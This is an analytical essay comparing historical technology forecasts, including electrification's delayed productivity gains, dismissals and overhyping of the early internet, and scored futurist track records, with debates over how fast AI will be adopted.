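By 1919 electricity supplied half of all factory power, but productivity was growing slightly more slowly than in the 1890s. From these figures, an observer in 1919 could have concluded that electricity had no effect on manufacturing. Output per hour then rose 72% by 1929, whereas a forecast of continued growth at 1.1% a year would have implied a rise of about 12%.

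### David's explanation

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that this should not be surprising. By 1990, about as much time had passed since Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor as had passed between Edison's lamp of 1879 and 1900. In 1900 electricity drove about 5% of factory machinery, and it took roughly two more decades to reach half.

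David blamed the delay mainly on existing factories. According to the passages Pethokoukis quotes, a mill built around shafts and belts could still make money, so replacing it before it wore out did not pay. The new kind of factory also needed architects and electrical engineers who knew how to design one, and they could learn only by building such factories in many industries and places.

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning it is used across most of the economy and its gains depend on further inventions and reorganisation. David's article became the standard account of why the gains from such technologies come late. American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, and Pethokoukis writes that David looked prescient. But the faster growth lasted only about ten years. David explained why the gains from computers were delayed, but did not forecast how large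 they would be or how long they would last.

In their 1999 paper, Paul David and Gavin Wright gave electricity a smaller role in the surge of the 1920s. They found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major branches of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause. Electricity fits, especially since power from large utilities had become much cheaper after about 1914. But mass immigration from Europe also ended in those years, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers now had strong reasons to use workers' time well and to keep the workers they had trained. In studies that divide the growth of the 1920s among its causes, electricity accounts for between a quarter and a half of it, according to Will Damron's *Gains from Factory Electrification* (2025).

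### Was reorganisation really what took so long?

More recent research disputes the cause of the delay, which matters for any comparison with AI. The 2024 revision of *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) proposes that many factories were slow to adopt electricity because it was not yet worth its price where they were.

The economists used the fact that early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near a hydroelectric plant could get cheap power and those farther away could not. Cheap power should have mattered more in industries that already used a lot of power. The economists therefore compared how the productivity gap between these industries and others changed in urban counties with and without a hydroelectric plant nearby. The gap was already widening near the plants by 1900, and by 1920 it had grown about 10% more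 there than elsewhere. Factories near the plants also changed their mix of workers and used more machinery within about ten years of getting electricity.

When the same team compared industries regardless of location, they found the long delay that David described. Both results can be true, because the gains came quickly where power was cheap and slowly in the country as a whole. If so, reorganising a factory may have been less of an obstacle than the standard account suggests.

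Damron's study of North Carolina supports part of this. He collected state reports on 714 cotton mills and found that mills became more productive when they electrified. The share using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. The factories he studied were more likely to adopt electricity if they were within about 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. Corporations adopted it more often than partnerships and individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Factories with steam engines switched more readily than those with water wheels, which fits David's point about old equipment that still worked.

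Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) make a different criticism in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* They looked for a productivity surge from electricity outside the United States, comparing manufacturing there with manufacturing in Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general boost. Across 108 British industries in the early 1930s, the link between electricity use and productivity was moderate at best. David could reply that these countries had not yet electrified enough. By Ristuccia and Solomou's figures, the other four used about as much electricity per worker in the mid-1930s as the United States had in 1920, when the American surge was only beginning. Still, the American surge is only one case, and the other four countries do not show that a surge always follows electrification.

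### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known argument that uses electricity as a guide to AI is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They divide the path from a new method to its effects on society into stages, each with its own speed. Narayanan gave examples of these stages for AI in a talk with the same title, and the history of factory power fits them too.

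| Stage | Factory electricity | AI (Narayanan's examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | the dynamo and the electric motor | large language models |
| Product | reliable industrial motors, sold from 1885 | a code editor with AI built in |
| Early adoption | a motor turning the old line shafts | individuals making simple apps |
| Adaptation | a motor on each machine, in a new layout | software tailored to each person |

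Researchers can improve a language model in months. A company then has to build a product reliable enough for a particular job. Its customers have to learn what the product is good for, and may then need to change who does which work and who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last stages to limit the overall speed, especially where errors are dangerous, as in medicine. They conclude that the large economic and social effects of AI will take decades.

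"AI as Normal Technology" does not forecast that little will change. Its opening says that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact", and it names electricity and the internet as normal technologies in this sense. A law professor's review in Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, predicted that people would misread the label. Prospect reports Narayanan's view that AI will be as transformative as electricity or the internet, which people now use to divide history into before and after. A forecast that work will not have changed by 2060 would contradict the essay as much as a forecast of complete upheaval by 2030.

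In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. According to a summary of the guide, they maintained that putting AI to meaningful use takes time, even though anyone can open a chatbot at once. That November they published a list of shared views with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that an AI able to do essentially everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed soon. The forecast that AI will take decades to transform the world therefore depends on no such system arriving soon, and the two groups disagree about how likely that is.

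### The replies

The simplest reply is that adopting software doesn't require rewiring a building. Factories in 1900 were slow to adopt electricity because they had no cheap power nearby, their owners lacked money or already had working equipment, and few people knew how to design the new kind of plant. The first two causes hardly apply to AI, since any firm with an internet connection can buy the same AI as its largest competitor, and a subscription costs far less than a building. Research by Fiszbein and colleagues strengthens this reply, because the factories that did have cheap power seem to have changed within about a decade.

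The other two causes apply to AI at least in part. Many firms depend on old software and incomplete records, which a bank cannot replace any more easily than a mill owner could replace his shafts. Few managers have organised work around AI, so managers may have to learn by trial and error, as factory architects did.

Unlike an electric motor, AI might speed up this learning. It can write the code that connects an old database to a new program, or draft instructions for staff. An AI that could take over a whole job as a newly hired person does would need even less preparation, since firms already know how to absorb new employees. This is probably the most serious objection to the analogy. But someone still has to check the work and accept responsibility for it, and regulators and courts may not move any faster. How much the objection matters depends on whether technical work or human approval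 causes most of the delay, which probably differs between an advertising agency and a hospital.

Critics can also point to technologies that spread quickly. Even electricity did in some trades, such as printing, where firms switched early to a separate motor on each machine. Individuals have taken up AI chatbots faster than they took up the internet. Narayanan responds by looking at how much people use them. Based on a 2024 survey, he put generative AI's share of American working hours at between 0.5 and 3.5%. That is a fair point about impact in 2024, but it gives no reason to expect the share to stay low.

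The blog post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't put AI in the same reference class as earlier technologies. The logic is correct, since a slow start is compatible with both views. Another version of the post grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The post disagrees with them about what AI may eventually do to human life, and the history of factory motors provides little evidence about that.

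### What firms report

The main official measure of AI use by American firms is a survey that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, from September 2023 to October 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about AI use in any business function, which also covers tasks such as drafting emails.

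Under the old question, the share stayed between 3 and 9% for most of the period. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, the analyst Dror Poleg fitted two straight lines to these answers and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. He calls the result exploratory because he estimated the turning point from the data. If this result is right, a forecast made in the summer of 2024 by extending the existing trend would have predicted an increase of about 1.3 points by October 2025, but the actual increase was nearly 5.

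The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that between 17 and 20% of firms reported using AI under the new question from December 2025 to early May 2026. Most of the jump from the old series came from the change in wording, so joining the two series would wrongly suggest that adoption roughly doubled in a few weeks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share under the new question alone had risen from 18 to 22% in eight months, or about 6 points a year.

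Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption of AI. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to be using it within six months, and about 9% were using it at the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). Their next forecast, about 22% by the middle of 2026, also seems to have been roughly right, though use may have reached that level a little late.

Other measures give much higher figures. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) puts the share at 46.6%, based on what businesses spend. Ramp sells payment cards and financial software, and its customers probably adopt new technology earlier than the average restaurant or building firm. The Census figures also count a shop with three employees the same as a bank with thousands. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study based on extra questions in the Census survey, found that 18% of firms used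 AI but these firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share was 50 to 60%.

None of these figures is directly comparable with electricity's share of factory power. A firm counts as an AI user even if it used a chatbot only once in two weeks, whereas a factory that ran one machine in twenty on electricity added very little to electricity's share. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Many of these firms may be at the same stage as a mill that had installed an electric motor but kept its old drive shafts.

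Reported effects on profit have changed less than adoption. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey (2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These are managers' own estimates, and managers can easily miss a small gain or credit AI with one that had another cause. Competition may also lead firms to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices, so AI could have large effects that profits don't reflect.

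Programming is a better test of the replies to Narayanan and Kapoor because programmers adopted AI early, their work needs no new buildings, and AI can write the code that connects it to existing systems. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it, and these steps seem to have kept most of the extra coding speed from leading to more releases and downloads.

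Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this kind of gap between what a tool can do and what reaches the public. But releases rose 30% only a few years after the tools appeared, which is faster than one would expect from the history of electricity. Crocker's manufacturers reported about the same gain in output in 1901, when factories had been using electric motors for 18 years. Those manufacturers were selling what they made, however, while downloads of the new software stayed flat, so it is unclear how much of the additional software anyone wanted.

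## The internet: dismissed, then oversold

The internet reached American homes much faster than electric motors had reached American factories, and within a few years well-informed people had both badly underestimated and badly overestimated it. In 1995 an astronomer ridiculed online shopping, and the inventor of a leading network technology predicted that the internet would collapse. By 1998 a government report had repeated a claim that traffic doubled every hundred days, and companies were raising billions of dollars to carry that traffic.

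### Stoll on shops, newspapers and teachers

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades, published "The Internet? Bah!" in Newsweek in February 1995. The column, reprinted in The Next Web's *Newsweek in 1995* (2010), disputes predictions that networks would replace shops, offices and classrooms. The last two claims in the table come from his 1995 book, *Silicon Snake Oil*, as quoted in The 1995 Blog's *Prediction of the year, 1995* (2015).

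| Stoll's claim | Kind of forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People will not soon buy books online | Diffusion | Wrong: Amazon opened in July 1995 |
| Online shopping will not make stores obsolete | Impact | Right so far |
| No online database will replace the daily newspaper | Impact | Right for about ten years, then mostly wrong |
| No CD-ROM can replace a competent teacher | Impact | Right so far |
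| No computer network will change how government works | Impact | Too vague to score |
| Video on demand will remain a dream | Feasibility and diffusion | Wrong: Netflix began streaming in 2007 |
| The telephone will not merge with the computer | Feasibility and diffusion | Wrong: Apple sold the first iPhone in 2007 |

Stoll thought online shopping lacked salespeople and a trustworthy way to send money. Engineers soon made online payments secure, and buyers turned out not to need salespeople. But shopping moved online slowly. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), online sales made up 0.6% of American retail sales at the end of 1999. The bureau puts the share at 17.1% for the second quarter of 2026, so about five-sixths of retail spending still happens offline 31 years after Stoll's column.

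American daily newspapers sold about 58 million copies each weekday in 1995. Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023) puts daily circulation, print and digital combined, at 20.9 million in 2022 and dates the industry's decline from the mid-2000s. Many former subscribers read the news on newspapers' own websites, so the internet has replaced printed copies more than it has replaced newspapers themselves. The internet has not replaced teachers either, since American public schools employ more of them than in 1995. When schools taught online during the pandemic, pupils generally learned less than usual.

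Many of Stoll's complaints were accurate when he made them. He spent 15 minutes looking online for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and found a biography by an eighth grader, a broken computer game and a picture of a London monument. Google made such searches easy within about four years. Stoll judged the internet by its first version, a habit Pessimists Archive calls "beta bias". His claims about what people want from each other, such as good teachers and live concerts, have held up better.

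Stoll also called telecommuting "baloney". Americans still worked only about 7% of their paid days at home in 2019, but the share has been above a quarter since the pandemic. In 2010 Stoll cheerfully admitted that the column was wrong, and said he had been trying to counter the many commentators who claimed the internet would solve everyone's problems.

### Metcalfe's collapse

Robert Metcalfe invented Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and founded the networking company 3Com. In InfoWorld magazine in December 1995, he predicted that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". Elon University's database of early internet predictions includes the quotation.

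This was a forecast about feasibility, since Metcalfe doubted that the network could carry many more users. In other extracts from the column at Elon University, he noted that the verdict in the O.J. Simpson trial had just overloaded the network's circuits. Customers paid a flat rate however much they used, so he thought providers would never earn enough to add capacity. He also expected local telephone companies to neglect faster home connections, and rival standards to split the web.

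Metcalfe did not define a collapse in the column. He later defined it as more than 50,000 people losing access for more than an hour, a definition quoted in July 1996 in a message by the network consultant Kent England (1996), *Metcalfes "imminent death of the internet" prediction*. When Metcalfe conceded defeat to a mailing list of network operators in April 1997, he used a much stricter test, the "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lose a billion hours of access. In the largest outage of 1996, at the internet provider AOL, users lost 118 million hours in one day. That was more than two thousand times the loss needed to meet his first definition but only about an eighth of a gigalapse, so his forecast came true only by the first definition.

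Neither definition describes a collapse of the internet. Bradner (1997), in *Was Bob a year too early?*, objected that the internet consists of many providers, and one can fail while the rest keep working. England added that if the number of users kept growing, a gigalapse would eventually happen without proving Metcalfe right. In October 2021 Facebook and its sister services went offline for about six hours. Their some three billion users lost roughly 18 billion hours in total, but the rest of the internet kept working.

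England also scored the column's ten predictions and gave Metcalfe credit for four, including disappointed investors and slow growth in digital money. The score was generous, because one of the four was that users would drift back to television, which England himself thought untrue. Another operator on the list, Paul Vixie, said Metcalfe had misunderstood how engineers predict growth and how capacity responds to demand. Metcalfe had treated the network's capacity as nearly fixed, much as Newcomb had treated the design of a flying machine.

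Metcalfe had promised to eat the column if he was wrong. At a conference in Santa Clara, he first offered to eat a cake decorated to look like it, and the audience booed. He then blended the printed column with some water and ate it with a spoon. He told The 1995 Blog in 2015 that he was probably better known for the mistake than for Ethernet.

### Krugman's fax machine

The most quoted dismissal of the internet is *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (Krugman, 1998), which the economist Paul Krugman, then at MIT, published in the magazine Red Herring in June 1998. He argued that technology had disappointed people for thirty years, citing a 1967 book by the futurist Herman Kahn that listed 100 innovations as very likely by 2000. By Krugman's count, only about a third had arrived. But he noted that the successes were mainly in information processing, which includes the internet, so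 the list gave less reason to doubt the internet than to doubt technologies such as undersea cities.

Krugman made two forecasts about the internet. The first was that its growth would "slow drastically" because most people have nothing to say to each other. He was attacking Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows with the number of possible connections between its users. Ten users can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the users roughly quadruples the pairs. Krugman was right that most pairs have little to discuss, but people needed only a few others worth talking to, and use kept growing quickly.

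The second forecast was about impact. By 2005 or so, he wrote, it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* calls the first forecast completely wrong but finds more to defend in the second. Nobody had measured the economic effect of the fax machine, so an exact score is impossible, but productivity figures give some idea. The economist Chad Syverson published these averages for American output per hour in 2017:

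| Period | Average growth |
|---|---|
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% a year |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% a year |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% a year |

Krugman also predicted in the article that productivity would drop sharply in 1998. It grew by about 3% instead, and according to Econlib (2014) he later admitted he had been wrong to doubt the boom. The boom ended around the date he had set for his internet forecast, just as fast home connections were becoming common.

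That does not make his comparison with the fax machine right. Economists usually credit much of the boom to better computers and to the firms that reorganised around them, and the internet's share is hard to separate. Output figures also leave out most of the value of free services such as search and maps, though Syverson concluded that this missing value was far too small to explain the slowdown. The internet changed how people shop, work and talk to each other, but it did not permanently raise measured productivity growth.

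Some critics have used market value, which is a worse measure. Snopes quotes the economist Steven Levitt and the journalist Stephen Dubner, who pointed out in 2014 that Google, Amazon and Facebook were together worth over $700 billion, more than the annual output of all but 18 countries. But this compares a value based on all the profits investors expect the companies to make in future with a single year of a country's output.

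Krugman's later explanation was also mistaken. In 2013 he said the passage came from a playful piece for the New York Times Magazine, written as if by someone looking back from 2098. Snopes found that the piece, published in 1996, does not contain the passage. Krugman then said he could not remember writing the Red Herring article and must have confused the two. He said he had been trying to be provocative and "got it wrong". The Red Herring article did contain one good forecast, of a crunch in raw materials within twenty years. Oil and food prices soared in 2007 and 2008.

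### Doubling every hundred days

While Krugman expected growth to slow, telecommunications companies were planning for growth that had already ended. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce reported an estimate from UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers, that traffic doubled every hundred days. There are 3.65 periods of a hundred days in a year, so the implied yearly growth is

2^(365/100) = 2^3.65 ≈ 12.55.

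Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, had been collecting the available measurements. He concluded in *Internet growth* that American traffic had roughly doubled each year since 1997, as it had in the early 1990s. The middle column below gives his estimates of the traffic carried during December, in terabytes, from *Bytes and bits* (Odlyzko 2002). The right-hand column shows what the traffic would have been if it had doubled every hundred days from the end of 1996.

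| December | Estimated traffic | Doubling every hundred days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 468 million |

By the end of 2001, the claim was too high by a factor of more than 6,000. Odlyzko admits that his evidence was often circumstantial, because most carriers kept their figures secret. One consulting firm thought traffic was tripling each year, but even that is far below twelvefold growth.

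The claim had once been nearly true. Traffic rose from 16.3 terabytes in December 1994 to 1,500 two years later, as people discovered the web, doubling about every 112 days. Repeating the claim in 1998 amounted to extrapolating from two exceptional years, like a 1965 forecast that extended the latest gains in the airspeed record.

The claim also survived because few people checked what it measured. In *off-topic*, a message to network operators, Odlyzko (2010) traces the Commerce Department's figure to a software company's white paper, which credited it to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. Odlyzko found that UUNET's own claims from 1998 to 2000 seemed to be about its network's capacity, not the traffic on it. At the end of 2000, O'Dell wrote that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold.

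Anyone could have used simple arithmetic to test the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko multiplied the traffic of late 1994 by 16 a year and divided the result for 2000 among a generous estimate of 500 million users. Each user would have been sending or receiving 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most had modems that could carry at most 28 thousand bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

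### Too much fibre

James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and that this proved American fibre supply could not possibly meet demand. Such claims helped companies raise money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Telecom's Fiber Pipe Dream* (2002), new firms spent at least $50 billion on cables, and Level 3 reportedly raised $6.5 billion before it switched on its first fibre.

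Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, estimates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001 companies laid five times as many miles of long-distance fibre, while better equipment let each fibre carry a hundred times as much. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500 times. Demand grew only about four times, less than the sixteenfold rise that four yearly doublings would give, because the internet used just 10% of long-distance capacity in 1997. Voice calls used 45% and grew 10% a year, and companies' private data lines used the other 45% and grew 40% a year. At those rates, total demand after four years was

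0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ ≈ 4.0

times its starting level. If internet traffic had really doubled every hundred days, the total would have been about 2,500 times its starting level, and even the new capacity would have been far too small. Executives who believed the claim could have thought they were building cautiously.

They also hoped that cheap capacity would create its own demand, but Odlyzko's figures for the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States suggest otherwise. When the network tripled the link's capacity in December 1998, traffic rose briefly and then returned to its usual growth. Fewer than 10% of American households had a fast connection in 2002, so most households could not have used much more long-distance capacity.

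The upfront price of a standard connection between New York and London fell from about $14 million in 1997 to $350,000 in 2002. Global Crossing, which had built cables across the Atlantic, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and UUNET's owner WorldCom followed in July. The telecommunications bust wiped out $2 trillion in stock market wealth, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Industry Fiber Optic Building Spree*. The false growth figure was only one cause. Governments had also opened telephone markets to competition, money was easy to raise, and each new network could undercut the last because its equipment was better.

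Use of the internet kept growing throughout. Traffic roughly doubled in both 2000 and 2001, and the online share of American retail sales rose from 0.8% in early 2000 to 1.5% in late 2002. By about 2011, companies were laying more fibre in the United States than in any year since 2000.

An investment can fail even when the forecast behind it comes true later. Suppose a company borrowed enough to build for two years of the claimed growth, or about 158 times its existing traffic. If traffic actually doubled once a year, it would take 7.3 years to fill the network. At 10% interest, the unpaid debt would double in that time, while newer competitors pushed prices down. The company would probably go bankrupt long before the traffic arrived, but its cables would still work, and someone else could buy them cheaply. Falling prices ruined the builders, but also made the internet cheaper to use.

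Metcalfe's warning to investors was as badly timed as the growth claim. In a forecast archived by Elon University, he said internet investors would suddenly realise in January 1996 that they could find no "greater fools" to take over their losses. The Nasdaq share index, which includes many technology companies, nearly quintupled by March 2000 and then lost 78% of its value. Even at its 2002 low, it was slightly above its level at the end of 1995.

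### The same two comparisons for AI

In 2025 and 2026, people worried about spending on AI have often compared it with the dot-com boom. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. He had an obvious interest in the second claim, but the history of fibre shows that both claims can be true.

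The comparison gives weaker support to the prediction that AI investors will lose their money. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, pointed out in October 2025 that the leading AI companies had real earnings, unlike many dot-com firms. Microsoft said that month that it could not build data centres fast enough for its customers, whereas ten of the largest American fibre networks had about 40 fibres in use and 570 in reserve in 2000. But a shortage in one year does not guarantee enough demand three years later. Global Crossing also found buyers quickly for its first cable, and its success led others to build more.

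AI companies could also leave less behind after a crash. A fibre cable can last for decades, and it can carry more data as the equipment at each end improves. An AI chip may be outdated within a few years, although the building and its power supply last longer. But a chip that quickly becomes worthless cannot hold down prices for as long as unused fibre did.

People who expect a great deal from AI make the opposite comparison, answering doubters with Stoll's column or Krugman's sentence. BloombergQuint recounts that Krugman's critics did the same when he dismissed Bitcoin, though his mistake about the internet is not evidence about digital money. Stoll's reasons are more useful than the fact that he was wrong. Someone who doubts AI because chatbots invent references is pointing to a defect that engineers are trying to fix, much like Stoll's failed search for Trafalgar. Someone who thinks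 patients will still want a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis is making a claim about what people want, as Stoll did about teachers. Neither similarity shows whether the doubter is right, since some defects can't be fixed and people's preferences can change.

### How quickly individuals took up AI

Surveys offer a more direct comparison. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked Americans aged 18 to 64 about their use of generative AI (programs such as chatbots that produce text or images). In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, published by the St. Louis Fed, they compared the spread of generative AI with that of two earlier technologies about three years after each reached the mass market.

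| Technology | Starting point | Share using it about three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 20% (1984) |
| Internet | opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 30% (1998) |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 55% (2025) |

The comparison of speeds depends on the starting points. Developers could already use OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, just as universities had used the internet long before 1995. Counted from 2020, generative AI took five years to reach 55%. The table counts the internet from 1995, and about half of American adults were online five years later, so the two would look about equally fast.

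The most basic IBM PC cost $1,565, or about $5,500 in 2025 money. Most people who went online in 1998 needed a computer, a modem and a monthly subscription. ChatGPT had a free version at launch and ran on phones and computers people already owned. It therefore spread quickly partly because PCs and the internet were already widespread, and its adoption is weaker evidence of how much people value AI than a similar rise in PC purchases would have been of how much they valued computers.

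The percentages also count someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe the same as a programmer who uses one all day. Bick and his colleagues asked about hours too, and found that workers used generative AI in 5.7% of all working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. The August figure is above the 0.5 to 3.5% range that Narayanan took from their 2024 survey.

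## What happens when long-range technology forecasts are scored

People still quote Newcomb on flying machines and Krugman on the fax machine because both men were wrong. This selection bias means that collections of such remarks can't show how often doubters are wrong. They also leave out the enthusiasts who promised great things from inventions that failed.

### Enthusiasts who failed

Newcomb was right about the rainmaking expedition to Texas, yet hardly anyone quotes him on it. The engineer Edward Powers had argued in *War and the Weather* (1871) that battles cause rain. Robert Dyrenforth led the expedition, which tested the idea with explosives in 1891. He claimed success, but a second publicly funded attempt the next year failed.

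Many more people believed in airships. In 1929 the backers of the Empire State Building announced that transatlantic airships would moor at a mast on its roof, but the winds there were far too strong, and no passenger ever got off. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* says that writers had expected airships to capture cities and destroy navies.

Nuclear power raised similar hopes. In 1958 Ford showed a model of the Nucleon, a car that would carry a small reactor and run for perhaps 5,000 miles before needing a new core. The US military had been trying since 1946 to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. President Kennedy, who cancelled the effort, told Congress in March 1961 that it had taken nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, and that a militarily useful aircraft was still very remote.

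This list contains only failed forecasts, so it is as selective as any book of doubters' mistakes. To measure an error rate, researchers have to choose forecasters or documents without regard to how the forecasts turned out, then score every forecast they find.

### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people often dismissed his views on AI by saying that long-range predictions fail. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) explains that he vaguely remembered people calling some group of science-fiction writers the "Big Three", searched for the phrase, and took the names that came up. Arb scored only their nonfiction, not the stories that had made them famous.

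Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them with software and by hand for predictions. Its scorers gave each prediction 2 if clearly right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if clearly wrong. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. The scorers also rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something "prescient" with no trend to go on.

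Karnofsky looked only at predictions that reached at least 30 years ahead. His percentages leave out the ambiguous cases and near misses.

| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / ambiguous | 23 / 29 / 14 | 129 / 148 / 48 | 19 / 41 / 7 |
| Share right, all predictions | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Share right, technology only | 73% | 51% | 41% |
| Share right, difficult only (4 or 5) | 48% | 58% | 6% |

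In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning to go, and that telephone screens would also show documents and passages from books. He wrongly expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. In 1949 Clarke predicted that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983, but by then only two landers had worked there for any length of time. Heinlein predicted that medicine would conquer the common cold, but elsewhere predicted that people would still be looking for a cure.

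Karnofsky found Asimov quite impressive, Heinlein unserious and Clarke somewhere in between. He concluded that one could call the three "mediocre" but not hopeless.

The difficulty ratings are harder to interpret than they look in the table. Only one of Heinlein's 17 difficult predictions came true. Without the difficult predictions, the three writers were right about equally often, at 42% for Asimov, 45% for Clarke and 42% for Heinlein. These rates are surprisingly low for predictions that the scorers considered on trend, widely accepted or already known at the time.

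Asimov and Clarke also did slightly better on difficult predictions than on the others. This may be chance, since Arb could mark only 21 and 24 of their difficult predictions right or wrong. Hindsight may also have contributed, because the scorers knew how each prediction had turned out, and a claim probably looks more prescient to someone who knows it came true.

### Kahn's hundred innovations and later studies

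Richard Albright's 2002 study assessed the hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000, the same list Krugman had cited when he played down the internet. Judges decided whether each innovation had arrived on time. Karnofsky puts the overall accuracy at about 45%. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half of those in other fields.

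Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who worked with Karnofsky and wrote *Futurism's Track Record*, thinks Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident because he takes "very likely" to mean 90 to 95%. If they gave every item a 90% chance and 45% of the items arrived, their Brier score was

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.0045 + 0.4455 = 0.45.

Someone who answered 50% to every item would have scored much better, at 0.25. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident but does not think this makes their ideas worthless. A reader who replaced "very likely" with "about even" would have had a well-calibrated list of things to watch for.

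In 2013, Shannon Fye and colleagues compared the accuracy of technology forecasts from government, industry and other published sources. Only two of the nine attributes they examined had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts based on quantitative methods did better than those based on judgement, and near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Quantitative methods were best for predicting when something would happen, though experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, extended the work in 2018 to forecasts with longer time spans.

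Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti studied forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They had experts judge the forecasts against published information and found them quite accurate by several measures. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than forecasts about technologies with mainly physical effects, such as weapons.

Karnofsky also mentions two papers from Muehlhauser's 2019 survey that report overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37%. He had read only the abstracts, and he warns that such figures mean little unless the reader knows how hard the forecasts were.

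However, Albright, Fye and her colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about computing or information did better than others. Albright attributed this to long-lasting trends, since computing power rose and its cost fell for decades. The explanation is plausible, but a forecaster can't use it to recognise a lasting trend in advance. Alvin Toffler also relied on trends in *Future Shock* (1970), and one of his main examples was the speed of travel. He listed 100 mph in the 1880s, 400 in 1938, 800 in 1958 and 18,000 for astronauts in orbit. The speeds of both airliners and record-breaking aircraft levelled off soon after the book appeared.

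### Luu's futurists

In a long review of futurists' predictions, the programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict than Karnofsky. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu* shared the review on a forum that September and summarised it as finding the record "overall quite bad". Luu chose futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and read predictions old enough to check. He graded them as literally as he could and ignored statements that something "may" happen, because such statements can't be proved false.

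| Futurist | Predictions Luu checked | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | a list on Wikipedia | 7% (4 of 59) |
| Michio Kaku | roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |

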